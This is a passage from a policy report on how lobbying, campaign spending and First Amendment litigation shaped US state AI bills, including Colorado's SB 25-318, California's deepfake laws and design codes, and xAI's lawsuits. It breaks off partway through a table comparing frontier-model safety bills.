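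Companies also lobby the governor, who can veto the bill or bargain over it. The public usually learns of this only if someone releases a letter. In August 2025 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, asked Governor Newsom to treat AI developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The talks over New York's RAISE Act were private, but the resulting changes became public. Governor Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and reduce the penalties, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's congressional website.

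Donors must disclose how much they gave and to whom, but not which provision they hoped to remove, so campaign finance records contain little information about bills.

### The recurring objections

The same objections appear in state after state, and each comes with a standard request for new wording.

| Objection | Change sought | What happened in one case |
|---|---|---|
| Key terms are vague | A higher trigger, such as covering only software that "materially influences" a decision | SB 25-318 limited the heaviest duties to decisions without meaningful human review |
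| Small firms cannot afford to comply | Exemptions below a certain revenue or staff size | SB 25-318 raised an exemption from under 50 employees to under 500, falling to under 100 by 2029 |
| Disclosure exposes trade secrets | A right to redact | AB 1018 allowed redactions, but not in copies for the attorney general |
| Existing law already covers the sector | An exemption for regulated companies | Bauer-Kahan exempted developers under federal financial privacy law from one section of AB 1018 |
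| State laws conflict | Federal preemption, or credit for complying with other rules | OpenAI asked Newsom for such credit |

The complaint about vague terms is strongest when a company has to decide in advance which of its tools the law covers. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, who would have had to enforce the state's law, shared this concern. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, Weiser (2025) pointed out that more and more ordinary software uses AI, so the two are hard to separate. But a higher threshold for coverage can let companies avoid the law. If human review exempts a decision, a company can pay someone to approve whatever the software recommends. SB 318 tried to prevent this by requiring that the reviewer consider the data and have authority to change the outcome.

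Small firms argue that compliance weighs more on them than on Google because much of its cost is fixed. Weiser wanted to exempt startups to give them room to grow. But an algorithm that wrongly denies someone a loan does the same harm whether the lender is large or small, so SB 318's exemption for small users of AI shrank over time. The exemption also counted employees across a corporate group when another part of the group supplied or paid for the system, so a large company could not avoid the law by running its software through a small subsidiary. Engine, the startup group, argues that even rules limited to the largest models affect the startups that build on them.

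The California coalition's best argument about trade secrets was that auditors would get sensitive information without being held to a standard of care or being liable for leaks. Drafters usually respond to this kind of concern by giving different readers different levels of access. Under AB 1018, the attorney general could demand the full document within 30 days, but the public could not obtain it through a records request. SB 318 required a company that withheld information to say so, explain why and release the rest.

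The objection that a bill duplicates existing law is the easiest to check, because anyone can read that law. Credit unions and other lenders told the California committee that federal law already makes them explain a credit denial and let the customer dispute the data behind it. They added that a right of appeal would force mortgage lenders back to a manual process that the industry has not regularly used for nearly three decades. But the federal rule on explaining denials does not require anyone to test a lending model for bias. Colorado's law addresses this gap by exempting banks only if their regulator's rules are about as strict and require regular audits.

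The patchwork objection is odd when a company makes it to a state legislature, because only Congress can override other states' laws. A state can only wait, copy its neighbors or accept compliance with someone else's rules. If every state waited, there would be no rules. Weiser called state action a "second best strategy" that Congress had forced on the states by failing to act. Copying is more promising. Engine reports that OpenAI, after opposing similar bills, endorsed Illinois's SB 315 as a kind of "reverse federalism", in which a few large states set a standard that everyone else follows.

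### Colorado's SB 25-318

In 2024 Colorado passed SB 24-205, the broadest state law on AI and discrimination. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, to assess their systems' impact, and to let people appeal decisions. Governor Polis signed it "with reservations" and set up a task force to improve it. After months of talks without agreement, the law's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, introduced a follow-up bill on April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended.

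The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have mostly loosened the state's AI law. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care and the duty to report discrimination risks to the attorney general. It would have limited appeals to decisions based on incorrect data or unlawful information, and excluded cases such as jobs that were already filled. It would also have postponed most duties from February 2026 to January 2027.

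But it also added duties. Impact assessments would have to cover labor law, privacy and access for disabled people. Notices to consumers would have to name the product and its developer and explain which personal traits the system evaluated. A company that could not provide accurate notices could not use the system. These notices were due in May 2026, eight months before most of the other duties. Business groups complained that the bill increased their burdens in some respects, and the bill's text supports that complaint.

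TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, wanted to change the bill, not defeat it. Its Colorado director, Ruthie Barko, objected first to the phrase "substantial factor", according to TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. The law applied when AI was a substantial factor in an important decision, and TechNet's members could not tell when it was. They hoped to limit the law to decisions that no human reviewed. SB 318 already did this for impact assessments, risk management programs and appeals, but not for notices. That left a fairly narrow dispute over whether people should be told about AI when a human had the final say.

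Barko's other main objection was the time allowed for fixing violations. The 2024 law gave a defense in court to a company that found and fixed its own violation, and it set no deadline for the fix. SB 318 gave the company seven days from discovery, which Barko considered far too short. The bill also required the company to show that the violation was inadvertent, did not result from negligence and affected fewer than 1,000 consumers. For a large company, that last condition may have mattered more than the deadline. A faulty system at a national lender could easily affect 1,000 people before anyone noticed, and the lender would then lose the defense however quickly it fixed the system.

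The Colorado Bankers Association worried about how SB 318 would affect fraud detection. The bill exempted anti-fraud tools unless they were a substantial factor in an important decision, and it counted banking transactions among those decisions. The association's president, Jenifer Waller, said the law would cover every approved or declined card payment.

Labor and consumer groups wanted people to be told when AI was making an important decision about them, and to be able to appeal it and examine how the system had been trained. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, told the committee that industry had received "90% of what they wanted" and still wasn't satisfied. Her organization was neutral on the bill. Weiser called the bill "inadequate" and recommended a one-year delay, with impact assessments required only of developers. Almost nobody supported the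 bill as written, and the health insurer Cigna was the only client listed as a supporter in the lobbying register.

Rodriguez came to the May 5 hearing with an amendment to replace the whole bill with a delay from February to April 2026. The Colorado Technology Association wanted a delay until the end of 2026. The Colorado Sun (2025) reports that Rodriguez asked the association's president, Brittany Morris Saunders, whether the bill was at least an improvement. She replied that if her board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill.

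Rodriguez then asked the committee to kill his own bill. Mark Baisley, a Republican senator, first proposed a delay until January 2027, which failed 3–4. The committee then voted 5–2 to postpone the bill indefinitely, which killed it. The hearing had lasted less than an hour. That afternoon, Polis, Weiser and several other leading Democrats wrote to legislators asking for the same delay the committee had rejected, but there was no longer time to pass a bill.

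This was initially bad for the companies, since the stricter 2024 law kept its original start date. But they got another chance in August, when Polis added AI to the agenda of a special session. Rodriguez's new bill, SB 4, required less disclosure than the 2024 law. A late amendment would also have made developers and users of AI jointly liable for harm, so that an injured person could recover the full amount from either. Companies objected strongly, and the bill was reduced to a delay of the 2024 law until June 30, 2026, which passed the Senate 32–2, according to TSS Colorado's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the original law in the House, took her name off the bill, saying that the technology companies "didn't want to be responsible for the products that they make".

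In May 2026 the legislature replaced the law with a lighter one. The industry therefore seems to have gained from refusing the 2025 compromise, although a federal lawsuit against the law, which the Justice Department joined, also helped.

### Divisions in the industry and pressure from the other side

Forseth also blamed the failure of SB 318 on technology companies' inability to agree among themselves. One disagreement is between AI developers and the businesses that buy AI, because each wants the other to carry the duties. SB 318 would have let developers avoid most of their duties by forbidding customers to use a product for important decisions, which would have left the customers responsible. Weiser, by contrast, wanted to move impact assessments from users to developers, partly because his office could not realistically police every business that used AI.

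The developers of the most capable models are also divided. Anthropic is a major funder of Public First, a network of political groups that wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future, a rival network backed by investors and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants lighter regulation and one national set of rules. It opposed the stronger version of New York's RAISE Act but supports the final one. A company's support for a bill can therefore be a sign that legislators have weakened it, but not always. The Illinois bill that OpenAI endorsed requires annual outside audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

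Unions and advocacy groups use the same channels as companies. California lets outside groups formally sponsor bills, and the Service Employees International Union and the advocacy group TechEquity Action sponsored AB 1018. Consumer Reports, the state's firefighters' union and Parent Voices were among its supporters. Such groups can also bypass the legislature, as when backers of a 2025 bill on children's chatbots turned it into a ballot initiative after Newsom vetoed it. Voters have become a source of pressure too. In November 2026 they rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

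### Lobbying and campaign spending

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026, according to the government watchdog group POGO (*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, 2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). These totals cover all of the companies' lobbying, including on chip exports, government contracts and antitrust, and federal reports don't show how much they spent on any one bill.

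In California, Google, Meta and other technology interests gave at least 20% of the money that went to outside groups spending on the 2026 legislative races, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). An individual can give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, but there is no limit on independent spending, such as advertisements made without the campaign's involvement. Total spending on the state's legislative races had passed $128 million by October 29, up from $74 million in 2022.

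In federal races, AI super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Fortune (2026) found that by June, groups that favored stricter rules had spent nearly $28 million and groups that favored lighter ones $22 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit at the center of its network, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). These figures contradict an advocate of regulation, quoted by POGO, who says that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

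The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Opponents of regulation could claim they had punished Bores for a strong bill, but they did not get a friendlier member of Congress.

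The general election went badly for both camps. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) covers AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together, which spent $250 million. Their candidates won the races that were never in doubt, but most of the money they spent on competitive races supported candidates who lost.

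Campaign spending may affect bills even when it fails to win elections. A legislator who saw $8 million spent against Bores may hesitate to sponsor a bill like his, even if the advertisements did not decide the race. Trackers would miss this effect because they don't count bills that nobody introduces.

### Did lobbying cause the changes?

The usual evidence of influence is that companies objected to a provision and the sponsor then removed it. This suggests influence, but the removal often has other possible explanations. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom about California's frontier rules, and two super PACs opposed to AI regulation launched. At the end of the month, SB 53 lost its audit requirement. But the Appropriations Committees were also trimming hundreds of bills then, and Wiener already had reason to be cautious after the veto of SB 1047. Any one of these could explain the removal.

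Sponsors may also include provisions they expect to trade away, so some apparent victories for lobbyists remove nothing the sponsor expected to keep. The order of events sometimes rules out an explanation. The spending against Bores in 2026 cannot have caused Hochul to weaken the RAISE Act in 2025, although Leading the Future had announced its launch, with about $100 million, before she struck the deal.

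AB 1018 provides better evidence because the committee stated that the bill's author, Bauer-Kahan, was responding to particular objections, and because the requests can be compared with the results. The Chamber's coalition got one of its demands in full, the removal of the opt-out, and parts of several others. Bauer-Kahan may still have made the changes to win votes in the Senate, where a similar bill of hers had died without a floor vote the year before. Despite the concessions, she held AB 1018 back on the eve of adjournment in September 2025, partly because of technology companies' concerns, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025).

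Counting amendments can also understate industry's influence, because sponsors leave some provisions out from the start. The coalition thanked Bauer-Kahan for not including a private right of action. If she omitted it because she expected industry to oppose it, industry shaped the bill without asking for an amendment.

Most academic research on lobbying predates AI bills. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four coauthors followed 98 issues in Washington and found little relationship between how much money a side had and whether it won. Policy did not change at all on most of the issues, which favored whoever preferred the status quo. The AI cases fit this pattern fairly well. Where no AI law exists, companies that oppose one need only a stalemate. Colorado already had a law, so a stalemate in May 2025 helped the law's supporters, and companies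 had to keep pressing for a delay.

Studies of bill text can trace influence more directly. In "Who Passes Business's 'Model Bills'?" (2014), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez compared state legislation with drafts from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a group in which companies and conservative legislators write bills together. Legislators with less staff and time were more likely to use the drafts. The same method could work for AI bills if researchers had the redlines that lobbyists send to sponsors. Finding a company's wording in the next version of a bill would be much stronger evidence of influence than finding that a change followed the company's objection.

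## Free-speech objections and the redrafting they cause

Opponents of an AI bill often argue that it would violate the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that bars government from restricting speech. Unlike most objections, this one can succeed even after the bill becomes law, because a judge who agrees with it will block the state from enforcing the law. A state that loses such a case usually has to pay the other side's legal fees. Legislators therefore have reason to change a bill when they expect a lawsuit, and to pass a new version when the state loses one.

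### The legal tests

A city can fairly easily ban all loudspeakers after 10 p.m. because the rule doesn't depend on what anyone says. If it bans only loudspeaker messages about political candidates, the rule is content-based, and a court will apply strict scrutiny, which requires the city to show that it has a compelling reason for the rule and that no less restrictive rule would work. Most laws fail this test. A ban on messages that criticize candidates is even more suspect because it discriminates by viewpoint, forbidding criticism while allowing praise.

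The First Amendment also limits the government's power to make people say things. Courts are more lenient when a business has to give customers factual, uncontroversial information about what it sells, such as the calories in a hamburger. Under the test from the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, such a requirement must be reasonably related to the state's aim and not unduly burdensome. But in 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, instead applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate content. Many AI bills require companies to publish something, so whether they survive a legal challenge can depend heavily on which test a court chooses.

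A plaintiff can ask a court to protect only the plaintiff's own speech (an "as-applied" challenge) or to strike down the law for everyone (a "facial" challenge). The Supreme Court made facial challenges harder in 2024 in *Moody v. NetChoice*. A court must now consider everything the law covers and weigh its unconstitutional applications against the rest. If too many are unconstitutional, the law is overbroad. A court can also strike down a law as vague if people cannot tell what it forbids.

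Lawsuits that raise free-speech objections often also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal statute. It protects websites and apps from liability for what their users post, and it overrides conflicting state laws. It doesn't protect the user who wrote the post. It is much less clear whether it protects a company whose own AI generated the content.

### California's election deepfake laws

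In September 2024, Governor Newsom signed two bills on "materially deceptive" election content, meaning audio or images altered so that a reasonable person would think they were real. AB 2839 banned knowingly distributing such content with malice around an election if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. AB 2655 required large platforms to find and remove such content.

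Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos as "Mr Reagan", sued minutes after the signing, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case history by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. He had used an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice to make her appear to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk's social media platform X and the satirical website The Babylon Bee later filed their own challenges.

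In August 2025 Judge John Mendez ruled that a federal statute, Section 230, overrode all of AB 2655, and he declined to rule on the free-speech claims, as Adams (2025) reports in *Musk Wins California Free Speech Court Ruling on Digitally Altered Videos*. The law professor Eric Goldman had predicted this ten months earlier. His blog post *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law (AB 2839) Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship* (2024) pointed out that AB 2655 made platforms accept removal requests from anyone and held them liable for what other people posted. California appealed the ruling in September 2025.

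The court ruled more fully on free speech in the case over AB 2839. Mendez had blocked most of the law in October 2024, two weeks after Newsom signed it. His final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), explains step by step why this kind of law is hard to defend.

Mendez found that the law discriminated by content, because it applied only to certain topics, and by viewpoint, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. It also treated speakers differently, since candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. California met the first part of that test. Mendez accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest, and he cited the 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden and told New Hampshire voters to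 stay home.

The state lost on the second half, the requirement to use the least restrictive means. Mendez noted that victims could already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. He suggested narrower laws, such as one covering only false statements about when and where to vote, or one that only candidates who had suffered actual harm could use. He also thought California could have relied on fact-checking, and cited expert evidence that X's Community Notes and Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, were already doing some of this.

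The right to sue weakened the state's case. Anyone who received a banned fake could go to court, even against a person who had only reposted it, and Mendez wrote that this let almost anyone "act as a censorship czar". He also found the law vague, because a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might hurt the candidate with some voters and help with others. When he asked whether the law covered the Harris video that had started the case, the state's lawyer took no position.

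California argued that the law protected satire because satirists could avoid it by adding a label. The label had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. Mendez found that it would fill the whole screen in many videos, and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". The state offered to drop the size rule, but he still rejected the label because a requirement that applied only to satire would leave out more harmful fakes.

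The order is narrower than the reasoning behind it. It bars the state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, The Babylon Bee and the third plaintiff, Kelly Chang Rickert, but does not mention anyone else.

### The follow-up, AB 502

Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, who wrote AB 2839, introduced AB 502 in February 2025 to repair it. The bill did not pass that year but carried over to 2026. The Assembly gave its final approval by 61–17 on August 30, and Newsom signed the bill on September 19. It was an urgency measure, so it took effect immediately, in time for the November election. GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) contains the text and history.

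| Provision | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes covered | Those reasonably likely to harm a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result | Those "material" to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election |
| When it applies | From 120 days before an election, and for some content until 60 days after | From 30 days before, and for some content until 38 days after |
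| Who can sue | Anyone who received the fake, plus candidates, campaign committees and elections officials | The person depicted, plus candidates, campaign committees and elections officials |
| Satire | Exempt only with a label | Exempt with a label, or if a reasonable person would recognize it as satire |
| Label on a video | At least as large as the largest other text | At least 4% of the screen's height or width, whichever is smaller |

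The changes came in two rounds. The version that a committee considered in July 2025 already had the smaller label, the wider satire exemption and the limit on who could sue, all responses to the October 2024 ruling, but it still had the 120-day window. The shorter window and the "material" test came later, after Mendez criticized the words "reasonably likely" in the final ruling.

The new test addresses the complaint about viewpoint, since a flattering fake can be just as material to a voter as a damaging one, but it does so by covering more speech. AB 502 is narrower than AB 2839 on timing and on who can sue, but in one respect it prohibits more.

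The redrafted text probably still faces strict scrutiny, because it applies only to speech about elections. Whether something is "material" to a voter depends on the voter, so part of the vagueness problem remains. Legislators did not adopt Mendez's suggestion to cover only false information about voting procedures. That limit would have excluded most of the fakes they were worried about, such as an invented video of a candidate taking a bribe.

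In *AB 502 (Pellerin)* (2025), staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee also found it unclear whether the satire exemption would protect the bill from challenge. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, and the First Amendment Coalition told the committee that it would not. They argued that parody is protected speech "regardless of whether a person gets the joke", and that the bill would punish people who repost a fake they did not make.

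According to Kohls's lawyers, AB 2839 exempted satire until legislators, working with Newsom's office, replaced the exemption with the labeling requirement. If so, AB 502 partly reverses a late change that gave opponents one of their best arguments.

Newsom signed AB 686 on the same day. It extends an older ban on deceptive media about candidates until 2031, and that ban already exempts labeled content, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026).

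### Similar laws in other states

Minnesota's 2023 ban on deepfakes meant to influence elections has survived two challenges for reasons other than its constitutionality. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative, sued alongside Kohls and asked for an order blocking the law. The Eighth Circuit refused in February 2026 because she had waited 16 months after the law passed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). When X sued, the judge paused its constitutional claims while the Kohls appeal was pending but let it argue that Section 230 overrode the law, as Internet Cases reports in *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). That argument failed in December 2025 because X had not shown that the law could harm it. According to FindLaw, the law exposes users who spread deepfakes to charges,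 but not the platform.

Minnesota's legislature has therefore had no ruling to respond to. But in January 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191, which banned deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, according to The Washington Times (2026). She found that it discriminated by content and by speaker, as Mendez had found in California.

Montana's 2025 law was milder than California's. It let campaigns run negative AI-generated ads within 60 days of an election if the ads carried a disclaimer, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Even so, in September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing it against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and his political committee.

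Bartel had faced three complaints over AI-made mailers. Just before the court hearing, the state's political regulator conceded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). Watters still ruled that Bartel had good reason to fear prosecution, as Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*. Montana's legislature next meets in 2027, so it could not have fixed the law before the election.

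Some election labeling rules can survive free-speech objections. The Montana rule was vulnerable for the same reason as AB 2839, because it applied only to ads that attacked a candidate or party or otherwise deceived voters. A separate California law, AB 2355, requires campaign committees to label their own AI-generated ads regardless of which side the ads help. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024) that the 2024 order against AB 2839 did not affect AB 2355.

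### Children's design codes

California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 regulates how companies build websites and apps that children are likely to use, for example by requiring strong privacy settings by default. NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, sued to block the whole law, and the case has reached the Ninth Circuit twice.

In 2024 the court kept a block on the law's requirement that companies assess and report the risks their services pose to children. It reasoned that the requirement made companies give opinions on whether their content might harm children and then act on those opinions, in effect censoring for the state. The ruling matters for AI bills because many of them require impact assessments. But an assessment that measures whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men doesn't have this weakness, because it requires a company to describe how its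 product performs rather than judge anyone's speech.

In the second ruling, on March 12, 2026, the court held that NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for a facial challenge to the definition of who is covered or to the duty to estimate users' ages. But it kept the block on the provisions restricting the use of children's data and "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they would not otherwise make. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that the court found these two provisions likely to be unconstitutionally vague because they depended on whether a practice was "materially detrimental" to a child's health or well-being. Similar terms in other states' design codes could invite new lawsuits there, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

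Both sides announced that they had won. NetChoice said the law was "hanging on by a thread" in a statement published by MLex, *NetChoice calls appeals court decision on Calif. kids' code 'a major victory'* (2026). In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns for privacy, called the decision a rebuke of NetChoice's overbroad tactics. EPIC has the better case on how much of the law the court unblocked. But Holland & Knight warned that the code might remain unenforceable for some time if NetChoice renewed its challenge, because the state had agreed to pause enforcement when NetChoice did so before.

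On September 10, 2026, before the case was over, Newsom signed AB 226, which repeals and replaces the 2022 code. Although the state had lost several provisions in four years of litigation, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), by the business law firm WilmerHale, describes the new code as "similar but stricter". The new text also makes much of the old lawsuit irrelevant, although NetChoice could still file another.

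The state had some grounds for confidence, because in September 2025 the Ninth Circuit had largely upheld SB 976, a California law against addictive social media feeds for minors. In *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws* (2026), Ariel Fox Johnson, an adviser to the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, reads the two rulings as advice on drafting. She is a partisan source, since she filed a brief in support of the code, but legislators seem to have drawn a similar lesson. AB 1709, signed on the same day as AB 226, bans addictive features for users under 16, regardless of the content those features deliver.

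### xAI's lawsuits and the disclosure laws

The suits over deepfakes and design codes concern what people post and how children use websites. xAI has extended the free-speech argument to AI products themselves, challenging at least three laws that regulate them.

The most consequential free-speech challenge was to Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems. xAI sued on First Amendment and other grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case against the state. An order in April 2026 paused enforcement. In May the legislature replaced the law with a lighter one, SB 26-189, so no court decided whether the original was constitutional.

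Colorado's law covered decisions about loans, jobs and housing, and civil rights law has long restricted such decisions without anyone treating a loan rejection as protected speech. But a company like xAI, whose main product is a chatbot, can argue that a duty to prevent discriminatory output is a duty to change the content of its chatbot's answers. The argument is much weaker for a company whose software only produces a credit score.

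xAI has done less well against a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. A district court refused to block it, and xAI appealed. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law served "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. This is the language of an intermediate test for commercial speech, which is easier to pass than strict scrutiny.

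The case could affect many AI bills, since publication duties are the core of the frontier safety laws. A case on climate disclosures suggests how the Ninth Circuit might divide such duties. The court let California require companies to report their own greenhouse gas emissions but paused requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. Companies can measure their own emissions, whereas a report on financial risk involves a good deal of opinion. If the court is drawing that line, a duty to report an incident at an AI company would be safer from a free-speech challenge than a duty to publish views on catastrophic risk. A safety framework falls somewhere between the two, because the company describes its own procedures but also has to judge which dangers are serious.

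The third lawsuit challenges Minnesota's May 2026 ban on AI tools that make fake nude pictures of real people, which passed by a combined vote of 197–1. xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect. The court refused an emergency order and then, in September, a longer-lasting one. The judge wrote that a company truly afraid of irreparable harm would have acted sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Franson lost for the same reason. MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) suggested that Minnesota's law may also be easier to defend than California's because intimate images are further from protected political speech.

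Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a mother's suit against Character.AI over her son's suicide, declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's words were protected. The answer matters little for laws that require a warning that the user is talking to a machine. The warning is short, factual and about the product, so courts are likely to apply the lenient test for commercial disclosures.

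Even so, when Newsom signed a law in September 2026 requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers, the advertising industry objected that it "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026). That argument is harder to win than Kohls's because commercial advertising has less constitutional protection than political satire.

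### How the drafting changes

Legislators who want to avoid losing a First Amendment challenge often turn a ban into a labeling rule. This helps only if the label is small, applies regardless of viewpoint, and exempts satire. AB 2839 met none of these conditions, and Montana's law failed to meet at least the one on viewpoint.

Regulating design instead of content has worked better. Rules that limit addictive feeds or set privacy defaults have fared better at the Ninth Circuit than rules that depend on whether particular content is harmful. A design rule can also be stronger, because it applies to every user of a feature, while a content rule applies only to the posts that someone challenges. Opponents suspect that design rules are a disguised way to regulate content. NetChoice calls the design code a "Trojan Horse" for censorship, and the 2024 ruling on risk reports supports that suspicion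 for at least one part of the code.

Redrafted bills also often drop vague descriptions of harm. After the March 2026 ruling, a sponsor has good reason to replace "materially detrimental" with a list of specific practices or injuries. A list gives companies clearer notice, but it omits whatever the sponsor did not think of, which matters for AI because new kinds of harm keep appearing. AB 502 replaced one broad standard with another, which is one reason to doubt that it will last.

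Finally, redrafted bills tend to drop individuals' right to sue. Mendez's "censorship czar" passage gives legislators a constitutional reason to limit who can sue over speech, and AB 502 took away the right to sue from people who had only received a fake. But companies lobby against private lawsuits whether or not speech is involved, so the First Amendment does not fully explain the trend. According to WilmerHale, only one of California's 2026 AI and privacy bills, SB 1119 on children's chatbots, lets harmed people sue, and the rest rely on state agencies or the attorney general. Public enforcement would not have protected Montana's law, since the officials Watters restrained were the attorney general and the political regulator.

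### Censorship or product regulation

Civil-liberties groups have the stronger argument on election content. EFF's warning about satire had a real basis, because Newsom had publicly said that Kohls's video should be illegal. A law that lets officials or rival candidates sue someone over a political joke can silence people even if no case reaches a judgment. Even EPIC, which supported AB 2839 in court, conceded that the law "sweeps more broadly" than older laws against impersonation.

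The free-speech argument is weaker for rules further from political speech. Almost any rule about software affects something that appears on a screen, so if that were enough to trigger strict scrutiny, states could hardly regulate software at all. EPIC makes this complaint about NetChoice, accusing it of bringing sweeping challenges without the legal analysis or evidence that *Moody* requires. The Ninth Circuit largely agreed in March 2026. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again* (2026) takes the opposite side. It blames the Supreme Court for much of the procedural mess but still considers the code blatantly unconstitutional.

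Court rulings so far suggest that laws restricting political speech according to whom it hurts are the most likely to be struck down. Laws that require companies to state opinions about harmful content are also at risk. Design rules and factual disclosure requirements have done better, although some of those cases are still on appeal.

### Rulings and threats of rulings

Courts can block a law only after it is enacted, so a bill that fails in the legislature on constitutional grounds fails because someone expected a court to rule against it. The effects of actual rulings and expected rulings leave very different evidence.

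The effect of court rulings on redrafting is easy to trace. Judges blocked California's two deepfake laws, Hawaii's Act 191, Montana's disclaimer rule and parts of the design code, although the rulings on California's AB 2839 and Montana's rule protected only the people who sued. California then passed new versions of AB 2839 and the design code. The sponsors could read exactly what the judges had objected to, and their changes reflect those objections.

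The Colorado law belongs in the other group. The legislature replaced it under pressure from a lawsuit, the federal government and years of lobbying, without a court ruling to guide it. It could not know which provisions a court would have upheld, so it may have dropped some unnecessarily.

A court ruling in one state can also threaten bills in another. By January 2026, a Vermont Senate committee had *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025) in its file on S.23, a bill about AI-generated media in elections. Nobody can count the bills that sponsors quietly narrowed or never introduced after reading the ruling. California's committee analyses are the best available record of this caution, because staff discuss the likely legal challenge before members vote.

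## Frontier-model safety bills in California, New York and Illinois

The first of these frontier-model bills was California's SB 1047 in 2024. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 followed in 2025, and Illinois's SB 315 in 2026. Governor Newsom forced one set of changes with a veto, and Governor Hochul forced another with a chapter amendment. Legislators made most of the other changes, and courts had little to do with them.

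The table shows the main versions in order. In the statutes, the figure of 10^26 operations is the total number of calculations used to train a model. Some summaries wrongly describe it as a speed, in operations per second.

| Version and start date | Who is covered | Main duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Outside check | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed September 2024 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, and of some cheaper fine-tuned models; operators of computing clusters | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, no release at unreasonable risk, whistleblower protection | 72 hours | Auditor every year, from 2026 | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
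| RAISE as introduced, March 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety protocol, whistleblower protection | 72 hours | Auditor every year | 5–15% of computing cost |
| RAISE as passed, June 2025, to start 90 days after becoming law | Developers that have spent over $100 million training such models | Safety protocol, no release at unreasonable risk | 72 hours | None | $10 million, then $30 million |
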